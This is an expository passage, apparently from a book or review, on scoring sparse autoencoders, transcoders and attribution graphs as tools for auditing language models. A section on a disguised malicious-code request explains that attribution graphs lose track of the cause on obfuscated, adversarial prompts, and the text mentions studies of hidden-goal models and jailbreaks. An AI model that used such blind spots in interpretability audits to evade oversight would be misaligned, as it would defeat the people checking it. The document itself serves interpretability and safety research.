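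The score depends heavily on how the auditor deletes the activation. Suppose the clean loss is 2.0 and the spliced loss is 2.5. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, might raise the loss to 12, so the SAE recovers 9.5 of 10 units, or 95%. Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average, might raise the loss only to 7, so the same SAE recovers 4.5 of 5 units, or 90%. In both cases, splicing in the SAE raises the clean loss by a quarter. Exponentiating the loss gives roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, which rises from 7.4 to 12.2.

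Zero ablation is a very weak baseline. A program that gives 100,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of $\ln 100{,}000$, or about 11.5, so the zero-ablated model in the example does worse than uniform guessing. Deleting the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers wrote, and Gao and colleagues point out that even a very poor explanation can score highly against such a baseline.

Deleting one MLP's output raises the loss much less, since it removes only that layer's contribution. If the deletion raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.1, an SAE with a spliced loss of 2.05 would score 50%. That SAE would look far worse than the one that scored 95%, although it increased the loss by only a tenth as much. Percentages for different places in a network are therefore not comparable unless the losses behind them are available.

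Both baselines were still in use in 2026. Ognev and colleagues used mean ablation for their SAEs on four models of around a billion parameters. SAEs trained on a single model recovered 93.7% to 97.4% of the loss, with an average of 96.3%, while a dictionary shared by all four models averaged 95.7%. The difference was larger in KL divergence, which averaged 0.274 for the single-model SAEs and 0.330 for the shared dictionary, a fifth higher. For the Qwen3 model, switching to the shared dictionary raised KL by two thirds, from 0.186 to 0.309, but lowered loss recovered by only 1.6 percentage points.

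Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used zero ablation. He trained SAEs whose decoders contain far fewer learned numbers than a dense SAE's, and reports that one with 293 times fewer recovered 84% as much of the loss as the dense SAE. If the dense SAE had recovered 95% in the example above, the smaller one would have recovered about 80%, giving a loss of 4.0, twice the clean model's.

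### Converting the damage into training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a more natural measure. A language model's loss falls predictably as developers use more computation to train it, so a developer who knows this relationship can find how much training computation would produce an ordinary model with the same loss as the spliced model.

Suppose the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the training compute. (The exponent is invented.) The compute-equivalent share is then

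$$\frac{C_{\text{spliced}}}{C_{\text{clean}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{spliced}}}\right)^{20}$$

With a clean loss of 2.0, a model with a spliced loss of 2.24 performs about as well as one trained with 10% of the original compute. The same SAE has a loss recovered of 97.6% against the zero-ablation baseline of 12. The SAE with a spliced loss of 2.5, which scored 95%, leaves the model performing like one trained with about 1% of the compute. Loss changes slowly with compute, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute.

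OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. When Gao and colleagues replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the language-modelling loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes the resulting performance as equivalent to that of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute". The same SAE had a loss recovered of 98.2% against zero ablation, which Gao and colleagues reported in a footnote.

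This test replaced the model's activations at only one point, five sixths of the way through the network, so the layers before it ran unchanged. Gao and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens, which leaves out whatever GPT-4 does with long documents. But replacing the activations at that one layer reduced performance as much as removing nine tenths of the training compute would, and they found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. OpenAI estimated that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

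The result is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old, but no developer appears to have published an equivalent for a newer frontier model. Only a developer can easily produce one, because the conversion requires a series of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute. Work on open models has generally continued to report loss recovered.

### Replacing every MLP at once

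A replacement model is a harder test than splicing an SAE into one layer, which leaves the rest of the model in place, because interpretable features produce every MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues built one with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, the first of which has no MLP. The replacement model kept the original attention heads, which recomputed their attention patterns from the features' outputs.

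The test was whether the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, it matched on 50% of prompts. The match rate rose with dictionary size and was lower for per-layer transcoders than for CLTs.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this on passages from a public dataset, keeping only those where 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The prompts are therefore not representative of ordinary text. A typical one, from a patent, reads "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled".

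The two conditions probably push the figure in opposite directions. Dropping the tokens that 18L was sure of removes easy matches, such as the second half of a common phrase, and lowers the rate. Dropping the tokens that it got wrong probably raises the rate, because a model tends to be less certain there and a small disturbance can then change its first choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 100 tokens 18L is sure of 40, right but unsure on 25, and wrong on 35, and that the replacement matches it on 95%, 50% and 40% of these groups. The match rate over all 100 tokens would be about 65%, but the published figure would be 50%.

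The higher figure would not necessarily be more informative. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compared a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters to its base model. So many tokens are easy to predict that the two models agreed on the most likely next token 61% of the time, even though no one had tried to make one imitate the other. Without a filter like the one for 18L, a good part of a replacement model's score comes from these easy tokens.

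A match rate of 50% also doesn't mean that the features explain half of the computation. The attention heads do a large part of the computation, and the CLT doesn't replace them. But the match rate is a strict test of how well the CLT replaces the MLPs, because one bad error anywhere in the network can change the output. If the original model gives one token a probability of 41% and another 40%, even a tiny error can swap their order.

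The only match rate that Ameisen and colleagues state in their text is the one for 18L. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model they also studied, they give the reconstruction error:

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error, averaged over layers | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Top-token match rate | 50% of filtered prompts | none stated |

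The Haiku CLT had nearly twice the error, despite having three times as many features and almost three times as many active features. Haiku's match rate on comparable prompts may therefore be lower, but this is a guess, because a higher FVU does not always mean a lower match rate.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 50% figure without these qualifications, as the share of prompts from the Pile, a public dataset, on which the two models agree. The figure is better read as a result for one small model on moderately difficult tokens.

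*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure. It tested transcoder replacement models at four sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the smallest agreed with its original on 98.7% of tokens. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of the memory task being studied. This was a sensible way to check that differences between model sizes did not come from bad transcoders. But one task with a predictable format is much easier to imitate than a broad sample of text, so the jump from 50% to 98.7% does not measure progress.

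### Why errors grow with depth

The match rate is only 50%, even though the average reconstruction error is 11.5% per layer. Each layer of the replacement model works on the output of the layers before it, so errors carry forward.

The per-layer transcoder (TC) is the simplest case. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the replacement model's residual stream and the original's at the start of a layer. Let $x$ be the input to the original MLP at that layer, and $x'$ the input that the transcoder receives in the replacement model. Leaving out rescaling, the gap after the layer is

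$$\delta_{\text{next}} = \delta + \Delta\text{attn} + [\text{TC}(x') - \text{TC}(x)] + [\text{TC}(x) - \text{MLP}(x)]$$

The old gap carries over because layers add to the stream without overwriting it. $\Delta\text{attn}$ is the change in what the attention heads write, because they now read different streams and may attend to different tokens. The first bracket is the change in the transcoder's output caused by the change in its input. The last bracket is the only part that researchers measure when they report reconstruction error, and the only part that ordinary training reduces.

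Training also doesn't include the inputs $x'$. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs on activations from the original model, but a running replacement model feeds them activations from its own earlier layers, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Features with a threshold can make this worse, because a small shift in the input can switch a feature on or off.

Suppose replacing each of the 17 MLPs in 18L adds an error of size 1. If nothing amplifies the gap, the final gap is about $\sqrt{17}$, or 4.1, when the errors point in unrelated directions, and 17 when they all point the same way. If the attention heads and transcoders also enlarge the existing gap by 10% at each layer, errors that point the same way can produce a gap of about 40. Real errors could partly cancel instead, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

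*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports such experiments on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. CLIP splits an image into square patches, gives each patch a token, and classifies the image from one extra token that summarizes it. Replacing all 12 MLPs with CLT reconstructions at the summary token alone barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 61.33% and 61.74% on a benchmark with 100 classes, compared with 61.65% for the original. But the summary token still received information from patches whose MLP outputs were unchanged. Replacing the MLP outputs at the patches instead lowered accuracy on the same benchmark to 51.12% for one CLT design. On another benchmark, replacing all MLPs at all tokens in a version of CLIP with smaller patches lowered accuracy from 84.34% to 70.78%. Replacing the late layers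 lowered accuracy relatively little, and most of the loss came from replacing the early ones.

*Transcoder Adapters* tests whether later layers compensate for the errors of earlier ones. Its adapters are transcoders that learn how a reasoning model's MLPs differ from those of its base model. With 10 active features, they cut disagreement with the reasoning model on the most likely next token from 39.2% to 9.2%. This is much easier than replacing the MLPs, because the base model's own MLPs stay in place, unexplained. The researchers then swapped in adapters for only the first few layers, the last few, or a single one. The more layers they left original, the closer the output was to that of the reasoning model. They interpret this as evidence that each adapter imitates its own layer and that later adapters don't compensate for earlier mistakes.

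The result depended on how the adapters were trained. Removing one term from the training objective, called the bridging loss, kept the error in the hidden states low but substantially raised the KL divergence under partial replacement. Replacement layers can therefore have low error at every layer and still work properly only when used together.

### Which abilities survive

A spliced model with a good average loss may still have lost an ability that an auditor cares about, but few researchers have tested particular abilities after splicing. The clearest tests use protein and image models, which have an obvious task to score.

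*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests an SAE spliced into ESM2, a protein language model that supplies the input to ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. ESMFold normally reads all of ESM2's layers, so the experiment deleted every layer except the one under test. The typical distance between predicted and true atom positions was 2.9 ångströms with the original activations, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction, and 15.1 with every layer deleted. Calculated the same way as loss recovered, the reconstruction's score is 97.5%, although the error rose by a tenth. With the reconstruction, the spread between proteins was large, at 2.6 ångströms, so the average may hide some proteins that the SAE handles badly.

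*DifFRACT* (2026) covers a case closer to Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model. It replaced 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders, left attention unchanged, and added no corrections for the remaining error. It reports that on 512 prompts the replacement generated qualitatively the same images as the original, though not identical ones. That is encouraging for a replacement of this extent, but looking alike is a lenient standard, and there is no equally lenient standard for a loan decision or a line of code.

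Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) report the least reassuring result in *Line of Sight*. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The training data was a collection of captioned images, and an average of only five features were active per token. On held-out captions from the same collection, the loss recovered against zero ablation was fairly competitive with that of SAEs for text-only models.

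Rajaram and colleagues then tested the spliced model on three benchmarks of questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when they spliced in the SAE only at the image tokens. When they spliced it in at every token, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They think the likely cause is the difference between the captions in the training data and the complex multiple-choice questions in the benchmarks. The very small number of active features may also have contributed. The good loss recovered on captions did not predict this collapse, so an auditor who wants to rely on an SAE for a particular task has to splice it in while the model does that task.

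## Scoring how much of one answer an attribution graph explains

Splicing and full replacement give averages over many passages. An attribution graph, as Ameisen and colleagues described it in 2025, covers one answer to one prompt and comes with scores for how complete its explanation is.

### A copy that is exact on one prompt

A replacement model that runs on its own drifts away from the original, and for 18L the two agreed on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which holds for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt, record its internal values, and then alter the replacement model in three ways. They fix every attention pattern at its recorded value. They do the same with the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which a transformer rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer (the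 rescaling that the earlier formulas left out). Finally, at each layer and each token, they add an error term

$$\varepsilon = \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}$$

where $x$ is the recorded input to the MLP and $\hat{y}$ is the cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction of its output. The error term is a constant list of numbers. With it in place every MLP output is exactly right, so the next layer receives the right input, nothing compounds, and the final logits equal the original model's.

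That exact match is not evidence that the features explain anything. A transcoder whose features never fired would match just as well, because the error terms would contain the entire output of every MLP. A better transcoder leaves less of that output to the error terms, and the graph makes it possible to measure how much less.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

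### Nodes and edges

The graph's nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features (one node for each feature at each token where it fires), the error terms, and the likely next tokens. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for drawing such graphs. By default, the library includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already make up 95% of the probability.

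Once the attention patterns and denominators are constants, everything between one feature's output and another's input is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The input $h_t$ to a target feature $t$ is then a plain sum, with one term for each earlier node $s$:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}, \qquad E_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell \to t}\, u_t$$

Here $z_s$ is the strength of the source feature, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $u_t$ is the encoder pattern of the target. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ sums over every route from that layer to the target. A route can stay in the residual stream of one token or pass to a later token through one or more attention heads, with their recorded weights. If the source and target are at the same token and the transcoder has one decoder per feature, the formula reduces to the product given earlier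 for a pair of transcoder features.

Suppose a feature for "ZX4" fires with strength 5 at the postcode in the loan prompt. One head at the colon attends to that token with a weight of 0.8, which the graph treats as fixed. After the head's projection, the feature's direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder pattern of "poor postcode". The edge is then 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2. If "poor postcode" fires whenever its input passes 1.5, this edge alone is enough to explain why it fired.

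An error node's outgoing edges follow the same formula without the strength $z_s$. Error nodes have no incoming edges (Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere"), so a path traced back from the answer stops when it reaches one.

Computing the graph takes one backward pass through the model for each target node, which gives all of that node's incoming edges. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of edges, far too many to read.

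### Adding up the paths

An edge measures only a direct effect, and a feature in an early layer may act on the answer mostly through other features. To total the indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of all the edges into the same target:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|E_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |E_{s' \to t}|}$$

The entries in each row of $A$ now add up to 1 and give the share that each source contributes to that target. (Rows for nodes without inputs are zero.) The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ holds the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ that of the three-step paths, and so on. The influence of any node on any other, over paths of every length, is therefore

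$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends because no edge points backwards through the layers or tokens. The last expression gives the sum with one matrix inversion, without listing paths. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, a node's influence on the answer is the average of its influence on each of them, weighted by their probabilities.

A graph with one output, two features, one input token and some error shows how this works.

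| Target | Share from F1 | Share from F2 | Share from input | Share from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| F2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The input reaches the output through F1 with strength 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and through F2 with strength 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so its total influence is 0.52. Error reaches the output directly with strength 0.2, through F1 with 0.18 and through F2 with 0.10, so its total influence is 0.48. The two influences add up to 1 because every path traced backwards ends at either the input or an error node.

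### Replacement and completeness

The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that comes from the input tokens through features alone. In the small graph it is 0.52. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a paper on transcoder training, calls this score global because it is based on whole paths from the input tokens to the output, and a path counts only if it avoids error nodes.

Completeness gives partial credit. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates the definition, it takes for each node the fraction of its incoming edges that start at features or embeddings, and averages these fractions with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In the small graph the fractions are 0.8 for the output, 0.7 for F1 and 0.5 for F2. The output has no influence on itself in $B$, so the average needs a convention for its weight. Ameisen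 and colleagues' pruning code gives a next-token node its probability, which for a lone output is 1. Carrying that over gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6 + 0.2} = \frac{1.32}{1.8} \approx 0.73$$

Excluding the output from the average would give a completeness of 0.52/0.8 = 0.65. Either way, completeness is well above the same graph's replacement score.

The difference grows with path length. If every node drew the same share $q$ of its input from features and embeddings, completeness would be $q$, while a path of $L$ steps would keep $q^L$ of its strength. At $q = 0.8$, a two-step path keeps 64% and a five-step path keeps 33%.

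Ameisen and colleagues publish both scores for one prompt, a sentence from patent correspondence that 18L completes with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, completeness was 0.78 but the replacement score was only 0.37. These figures come from a single graph that they chose as representative, and are not averages. They also averaged the scores over 260 passages, filtered in the same way as for the match rate, but show those averages only in a chart. There, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

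Path length probably explains most of that improvement. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path of 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, close to the published 0.61 and 0.37. The agreement is partly luck, since the lengths and scores come from different prompts. But it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher because its paths have fewer steps where errors can enter, not because it reconstructs each step much better. This comparison doesn't show whether the original model also takes the shorter route.

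*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows that the same damage can lower the replacement score much more than completeness. The experiment used an editing method called MEMIT to change one fact in a model's weights, then drew graphs for the edited model with the transcoder trained on the original. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the median completeness by only about 0.06. On prompts about neighbouring facts, neither score moved much. One new gap on a main path would have this effect. If F1 in the small graph drew 0.1 from the input instead of 0.7, the replacement score would drop from 0.52 to 0.16, while completeness would drop from 0.73 to 0.53, and by far less in a graph with hundreds of other nodes. Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations over general text did not restore the replacement score. An auditor who reuses an old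 dictionary on an updated model could therefore fail to trace the very behaviour that the update changed, and completeness would barely fall.

### How a score can rise without a better explanation

Because the score uses absolute values, a dictionary that splits an effect into many opposing features can raise its score without explaining more of the net result. Suppose one feature pushes the output up by 3, another pushes it down by 2, and an error node pushes it up by 1. The net push is 2, and half of it comes from error. After taking absolute values and normalising, however, the two features hold 5/6 of the influence, or 83%. Features are counted separately, while each error node is a single list of numbers in which opposing contributions have already cancelled.

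The score also depends on which target the graph explains. In the loan example, "form" and "decision word comes next" raise the logits of "approve" and "refuse" equally. Suppose they add 4 and 6 to the logit of "refuse", while the income feature subtracts 0.5 and the missing postcode adds 1.5 through the error node. In a graph of that logit alone, error accounts for 1.5/12 of the direct influence, or 12.5%. Suppose also that the income and postcode have equal and opposite effects on "approve". In a graph of the difference between the two logits, the two large features cancel out, the income counts for 1 and the postcode for 3, and error's share is 75%. The default graph's score includes credit for features that only indicate that some decision comes next, so an auditor interested in which decision the model makes should ask for a graph of the difference, which Hanna and colleagues' library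 can trace.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a large fraction of the active features and edges on a typical prompt have basic, obvious roles, such as marking an arithmetic prompt as being about numbers. The model needs them, but they do not determine which number it outputs.

The number of nodes also affects the score. Of the four transcoder designs compared in *Cross-Layer TopK*, the paper's own, which distributes a fixed budget of features over the layers, scored 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness with 360 active features per token. A design with JumpReLU thresholds had the worst reconstruction error but came second on replacement, which the paper attributes to its 452 active features, since more features create more paths. In the extreme case, a graph that uses all of a model's own neurons as nodes has no reconstruction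 error, and Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that its replacement score is 1.0. Such a graph is not an explanation, because its nodes are the unlabelled neurons that the features were meant to replace.

A replacement score can also fall when the replacement model's predictions become closer to the original's. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint review of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. In the review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe training a set of GPT-2 transcoders further so that the replacement model's predictions would better match the original's. The KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the unexplained variance hardly changed and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. They suggest that weighting the training objectives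 differently might have worked better, but they did not pursue it.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs* scored graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using features that describe a whole turn, and both scores rose with conversation length. This may be because longer conversations spread the computation over more feature nodes, or because the token embeddings account for a smaller share of the influence. The paper tests neither explanation, so the higher scores don't establish that long conversations are easier to explain.

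### Pruning

A graph with millions of edges is too large for anyone to read, even if its scores are perfect, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their algorithm ranks the nodes by influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. It then recomputes the influences and keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The researchers call the thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and producing a graph a person can understand.

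To score a pruned graph, they count the discarded nodes as error. For a prompt that 18L completes with the last letters of an invented acronym, the cost looked like this:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 12 points. The next 82 nodes add 13 points, and the 99 after that add only 4. At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to the nodes is unexplained, partly because the transcoder missed some of it and partly because the auditor's threshold discarded some features. Changing the threshold can recover the discarded features but not what the transcoder missed.

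The August 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues handles pruned nodes slightly differently. They add the output of each pruned node to the error node at the same layer and token before taking absolute values. Pruned features that push in opposite directions then cancel inside the error node, so pruning appears to lose less than it would if each feature counted separately. They also find that heavily pruning a dense graph and leaving a very sparse one unpruned are both poor ways to reach a given size. Their rule of thumb is to train transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then prune the rest.

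The diagrams in published case studies are smaller still. Researchers pick the nodes that seem to matter, merge features with related meanings into groups called supernodes, and draw arrows between the groups. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, because they leave out uninteresting but necessary parts of the graph. At best, readers have a completeness score for the graph behind the diagram.

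Neuronpedia computes scores for hand-picked subgraphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines these scores so that only influence through grouped features counts as explained. A companion post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports averages of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two prompts about capital cities. Software formed the groups by testing how features respond to varied prompts. The replacement score means that, on average, just over half of the influence on those two answers ran from the prompt to the output through grouped features. Two prompts are too few to generalise from, and questions about capitals are among the most studied in the field.

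### About a quarter of the prompts

Scores measure a graph's coverage, not whether a person who reads it understands the answer. The only well-known figure for understanding comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who write that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In one successful example, a model given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" answers "Austin". In its attribution graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" lead to features that promote the name of some capital. Both paths converge on features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin. This is evidence that the model has not merely memorised the sentence, but works out the state as an intermediate step while also using a shortcut.

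The quarter is a loose estimate, which Lindsey and colleagues call difficult to quantify precisely. They do not state how many prompts they tried. If they had 10 successes in 40 prompts, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 40%, and if they had 100 in 400, from about 21% to 29%. Even those intervals assume a random sample, but the researchers chose the prompts as their work went along. They also judged the results of their own method, without a published standard for what counted as satisfying. They call the published cases a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools, and they say that they neither preregistered hypotheses nor made a blinded comparison before concluding that the graphs had revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed.

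It is unclear whether the selection of prompts raises or lowers the figure. Researchers tend to try short prompts whose answer depends on one token, which suits the method. But the team also sought out difficult behaviour, such as jailbreaks, invented citations and a model trained to have a hidden goal, which may be less common in ordinary customer traffic. To get a figure that applies to another setting, an auditor would need prompts drawn at random from that setting, a criterion written down beforehand, and at least two people judging each graph independently.

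A failed search for a feature is also ambiguous. In about half of the rhyming poems they investigated, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word that were active before the model began the line. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned, and the graphs do not show which.

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can see the key mechanism in a good graph in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, not counting experiments to confirm it. At this yield, if failed graphs take as long as successful ones, each success takes four to eight hours of expert work. That is little time for a research project but a lot for anyone who has to account for thousands of decisions.

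The quarter also does not mean that a quarter of the model's computation is understood. It is the share of answers for which the graphs revealed something interesting about how the answer came about, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even in these cases their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the graphs revealed 5% of the mechanism behind each of these answers and almost nothing behind the others, the success rate would still be a quarter, but the average share of the mechanism revealed would be near 1%. The 5% is invented for illustration, and no one has measured the real number.

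### A disguised request

Failures matter more to an auditor than successes. Ameisen and colleagues documented one in their graph for a request for malicious code, disguised with irregular capitals and scrambled letters. The model refused the request. Almost every node on the tokens of the disguised text was an error node. Features related to refusal were clearly active where the reply begins, but the graph did not show what in the request had activated them.

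Here the graph shows the end of the causal chain but not its beginning. Suppose the output draws 90% of its input from refusal features, which in turn draw 90% of theirs from error and the rest from the prompt. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Completeness, with the output weighted as before, is (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1)/1.9, or 0.52. The auditor's question is unanswered even though more than half of the immediate causes have a label.

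Ameisen and colleagues do not find the failure surprising, since a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on text unlike its training data. That explanation is persuasive, and it points to a problem for audits, because people trying to get past a model's safeguards write strange prompts on purpose. Error nodes are therefore likely to be most common when someone is attacking the model, which an average score over ordinary passages would not show. Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating how ready the method is for safety audits. They see a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the important computation, so they would treat a failure to find problems as only weak evidence that a model is safe.

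Error nodes are one reason attribution graphs fail. Graphs also show nothing useful when the deciding step is which token the model attends to, and that problem has separate remedies.

### Graphs from other laboratories

In May 2025 Anthropic released the tools so that others could draw graphs for open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as ones that "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. By the time of the August review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. That number measures interest in the tools, but there is no count of how many of those graphs explained the answer, so they can't be compared with the quarter that did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

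The review shows that several groups independently reimplemented the method and recovered many of the original findings on much smaller models. Gemma 2 2B, given a question like the one about Dallas, also activates features for Texas before features that promote "Austin". Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found useful features, such as one that fires only for years ending near 11 and promotes larger numbers, but also a strange one that promotes even numbers after odd inputs, which doesn't help with this task. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say the behaviours in these small models are often less exciting than those in Haiku. They also say that error nodes are in many cases "simply too prevalent" to trace the important circuits. Hanna and colleagues give the same warning about their own library, and add that graphs often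 miss features that matter for attention.

The scores published since then look better than the first ones:

| Source | Replacement | Completeness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | one prompt, 18L |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | the same prompt |
| Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues | 0.723 | not given | GPT-2, one transcoder design before further training |
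| *CLT-Forge* | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | 0.617 | 0.902 | 360 active features per token |

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, has the highest scores in the table, with 70% to 80% of the variance explained. Its example graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama 3.2 1B has only about a billion parameters. High scores on these models do not show that the method has improved on larger ones. Scores also depend on how the prompts are prepared. The review placed an extra token before each of its 260 GPT-2 prompts and left it out of the attribution, because GPT-2 has an enormous activation on the first token of a text. That activation also inflates variance explained. Two groups that treat the first token differently could report different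 scores for the same transcoder.

Some recent graphs don't use transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the case studies from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a model's ordinary neurons as nodes, and got similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two kinds of graph on 30 random prompts, keeping 10 to 100 active units. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but transcoders with a TopK rule did not. If neurons can do nearly as well, much of what graphs show may not depend on a dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train. A person or another model still has to find out what each neuron responds to.

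Shabalin and Piotrowski also drew a neuron graph for the chat version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, which is well above the 14 billion that Hanna and colleagues' library had reached. They used a short prompt on which the model can show distress, meaning strong negative emotional states, and traced the neurons affected by a vector they added to the model's activations. They then had Claude Haiku keep only the neurons whose meaning related to apology or distress. The technique therefore runs on a model of this size and can find relevant neurons, but the graph cannot measure what share of the behaviour they account for, because the filter removed neurons that did not fit the theme. Neuronpedia has since added graphs with interpretable attention units, so far for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

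## Adding what attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph can have a perfect replacement score and still omit the step that determined the answer. Influence that passes through an attention head counts as explained, whether or not anyone knows why the head attended to a particular token. Inactive features do not count toward the score. Each score also covers only one output token, and an answer may contain thousands.

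### Frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the attention problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" at the first mention feed features that promote the word "Sally" at the end. This shows that the model wrote the name because it was in the prompt, but not why it copied that word rather than another. For small models, researchers had already explained this with induction heads, which attend to whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. In this prompt, "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt". Because older methods could show this, Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs might count as a regression.

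Their other example is a prompt that asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(b)", but it does not show how the model picked out 1945. In a separate investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They guessed that attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to those features and copy the matching letter, but they could not test this with the graph.

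They found that this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts, though they give no count. For their case studies, they chose prompts where attention was not central. In the loan example, the graph's only information about why the assistant consulted the postcode is an attention weight of 0.8.

### Pairs of features

A head's attention weights come from scores. For the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, the score is (leaving out some rescaling)

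$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W x_j$$

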